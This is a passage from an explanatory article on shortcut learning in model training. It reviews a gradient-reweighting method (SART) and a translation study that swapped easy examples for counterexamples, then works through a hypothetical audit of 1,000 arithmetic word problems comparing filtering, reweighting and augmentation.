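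SART also changes the direction of some gradients. If A(s) is below 0.3, it removes the component of the example's gradient along the validation gradient. This makes sense when A(s) is negative, because that component would have made the model worse on the validation set. But when A(s) is between 0 and 0.3, the published formula removes a component that would have helped. If R(s) is above 0.5, SART halves the gradient from the answer tokens.

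Cao and colleagues tested SART on three synthetic datasets, using a model with 3.2 million parameters. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
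| Removing confidently answered examples | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| SART's weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| SART's gradient changes only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Full SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

Better detection doesn't explain the improvement, because the full method identified shortcut examples slightly less well than the simple filter in the second row, with an F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.69.

SART also had 500 validation examples that followed only the true rule. None of the eleven methods it was compared with added those examples to the 2,000 in the training set, which is an obvious alternative. Another problem is that 70% of the training data "follows the shortcut rule". If the shortcut supplied those labels, some of them were wrong, and SART may have been correcting label errors as well as reliance on a shortcut. These are the developers' own results on very small datasets, so they need independent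 confirmation with a pretrained language model and ordinary reasoning problems.

### Replacing shortcut examples with counterexamples

In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) gradually replaced shortcut examples with counterexamples when training a translation model. The model only had to follow a glossary, so the study does not test reasoning. An example counted as easy if an earlier version of the model already used every prescribed term without seeing the glossary. The shortcut of ignoring the glossary and translating as usual works on these examples but gets at least one term wrong on hard ones.

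Liao and Melero trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six mixes of 76,000 glossary examples, each combined with the same 682,431 examples of other language tasks. They tested it on translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian, none of which the glossary examples covered.

| Share of hard examples | Prescribed terms used correctly |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
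| About 52% (random sample) | 88.5% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 89.9% |

Making a quarter of the examples hard gave 71% of the total improvement. The pattern above 25% is less certain because each score comes from one training run. The random sample scored 2.2 points higher than the 50% mix, even though the two had almost the same share of hard examples.

The best mix here contained no easy examples, but this doesn't show that a reasoning dataset should leave them out. The model could already translate and only had to learn to consult the glossary. The easy examples were shortcut examples, which gave it no practice in using the glossary.

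### An audit of 1,000 problems

Suppose a developer checks a dataset of 1,000 problems for both properties before changing it. The problems are like the earlier one, "Ann has 5 coins, Ben has 3 more than Ann, and Cal has 2 fewer than Ben", where finding how many Cal has takes two steps. A shortcut is to start with the first number, add every number that comes with "more" and subtract every number that comes with "fewer". This gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, which is correct.

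If the problem also says that Dee has 4 more coins than Ann, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, 10. Cal still has 6 coins, and finding this still takes two steps.

The developer counts the steps in each solution and treats one or two as few. A short program then applies the shortcut to every problem and checks its answers against the answer key. The first row of the table shows how many problems have few or many steps and, within each group, how many the shortcut gets right or wrong. The other rows show how different interventions would change these counts.

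| Intervention | Few steps, shortcut works | Few steps, shortcut fails | Many steps, shortcut works | Many steps, shortcut fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 450 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Remove what the shortcut solves | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Remove what a trained classifier predicts | 45 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 155 |
| Add copies with an irrelevant fact | 450 | 450 | 400 | 400 | 1,700 |
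| Give shortcut examples a weight of 0.1 | 45 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 235 (weighted) |
| Replace 300 long shortcut examples with long counterexamples | 450 | 100 | 100 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Keep only shortcut examples, to test robustness | 450 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 850 |

The third row assumes that the classifier predicts 90% of the shortcut examples and 80% of the short counterexamples. The filter then leaves only 20 of the 100 short problems that require the intended method. Such problems are the most worth keeping because they give practice in that method without rewarding the shortcut. Removing only the examples the known shortcut solves keeps all 100, but leaves a small training set.

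Filtering also raises the proportion of wrong answers in the dataset. If 20 of the 1,000 answers in the answer key are wrong, the shortcut will almost never match them, so the first filter will keep nearly all of those problems. They make up 2% of the original dataset but about 13% of the 150 problems left. The developer should therefore check the answers to these 150 problems before removing anything else.

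Adding copies with an irrelevant fact is probably the best choice here, because a program can easily generate them and they include both short and long problems. But the shortcut would still be right half the time, far more often than a randomly chosen number would be, and the copies could introduce a new shortcut. If the irrelevant fact always came last, a model could learn to ignore the last fact whenever it mentions Dee. The developer could put the fact in random places, vary the names, and repeat the audit with this new shortcut as the baseline.
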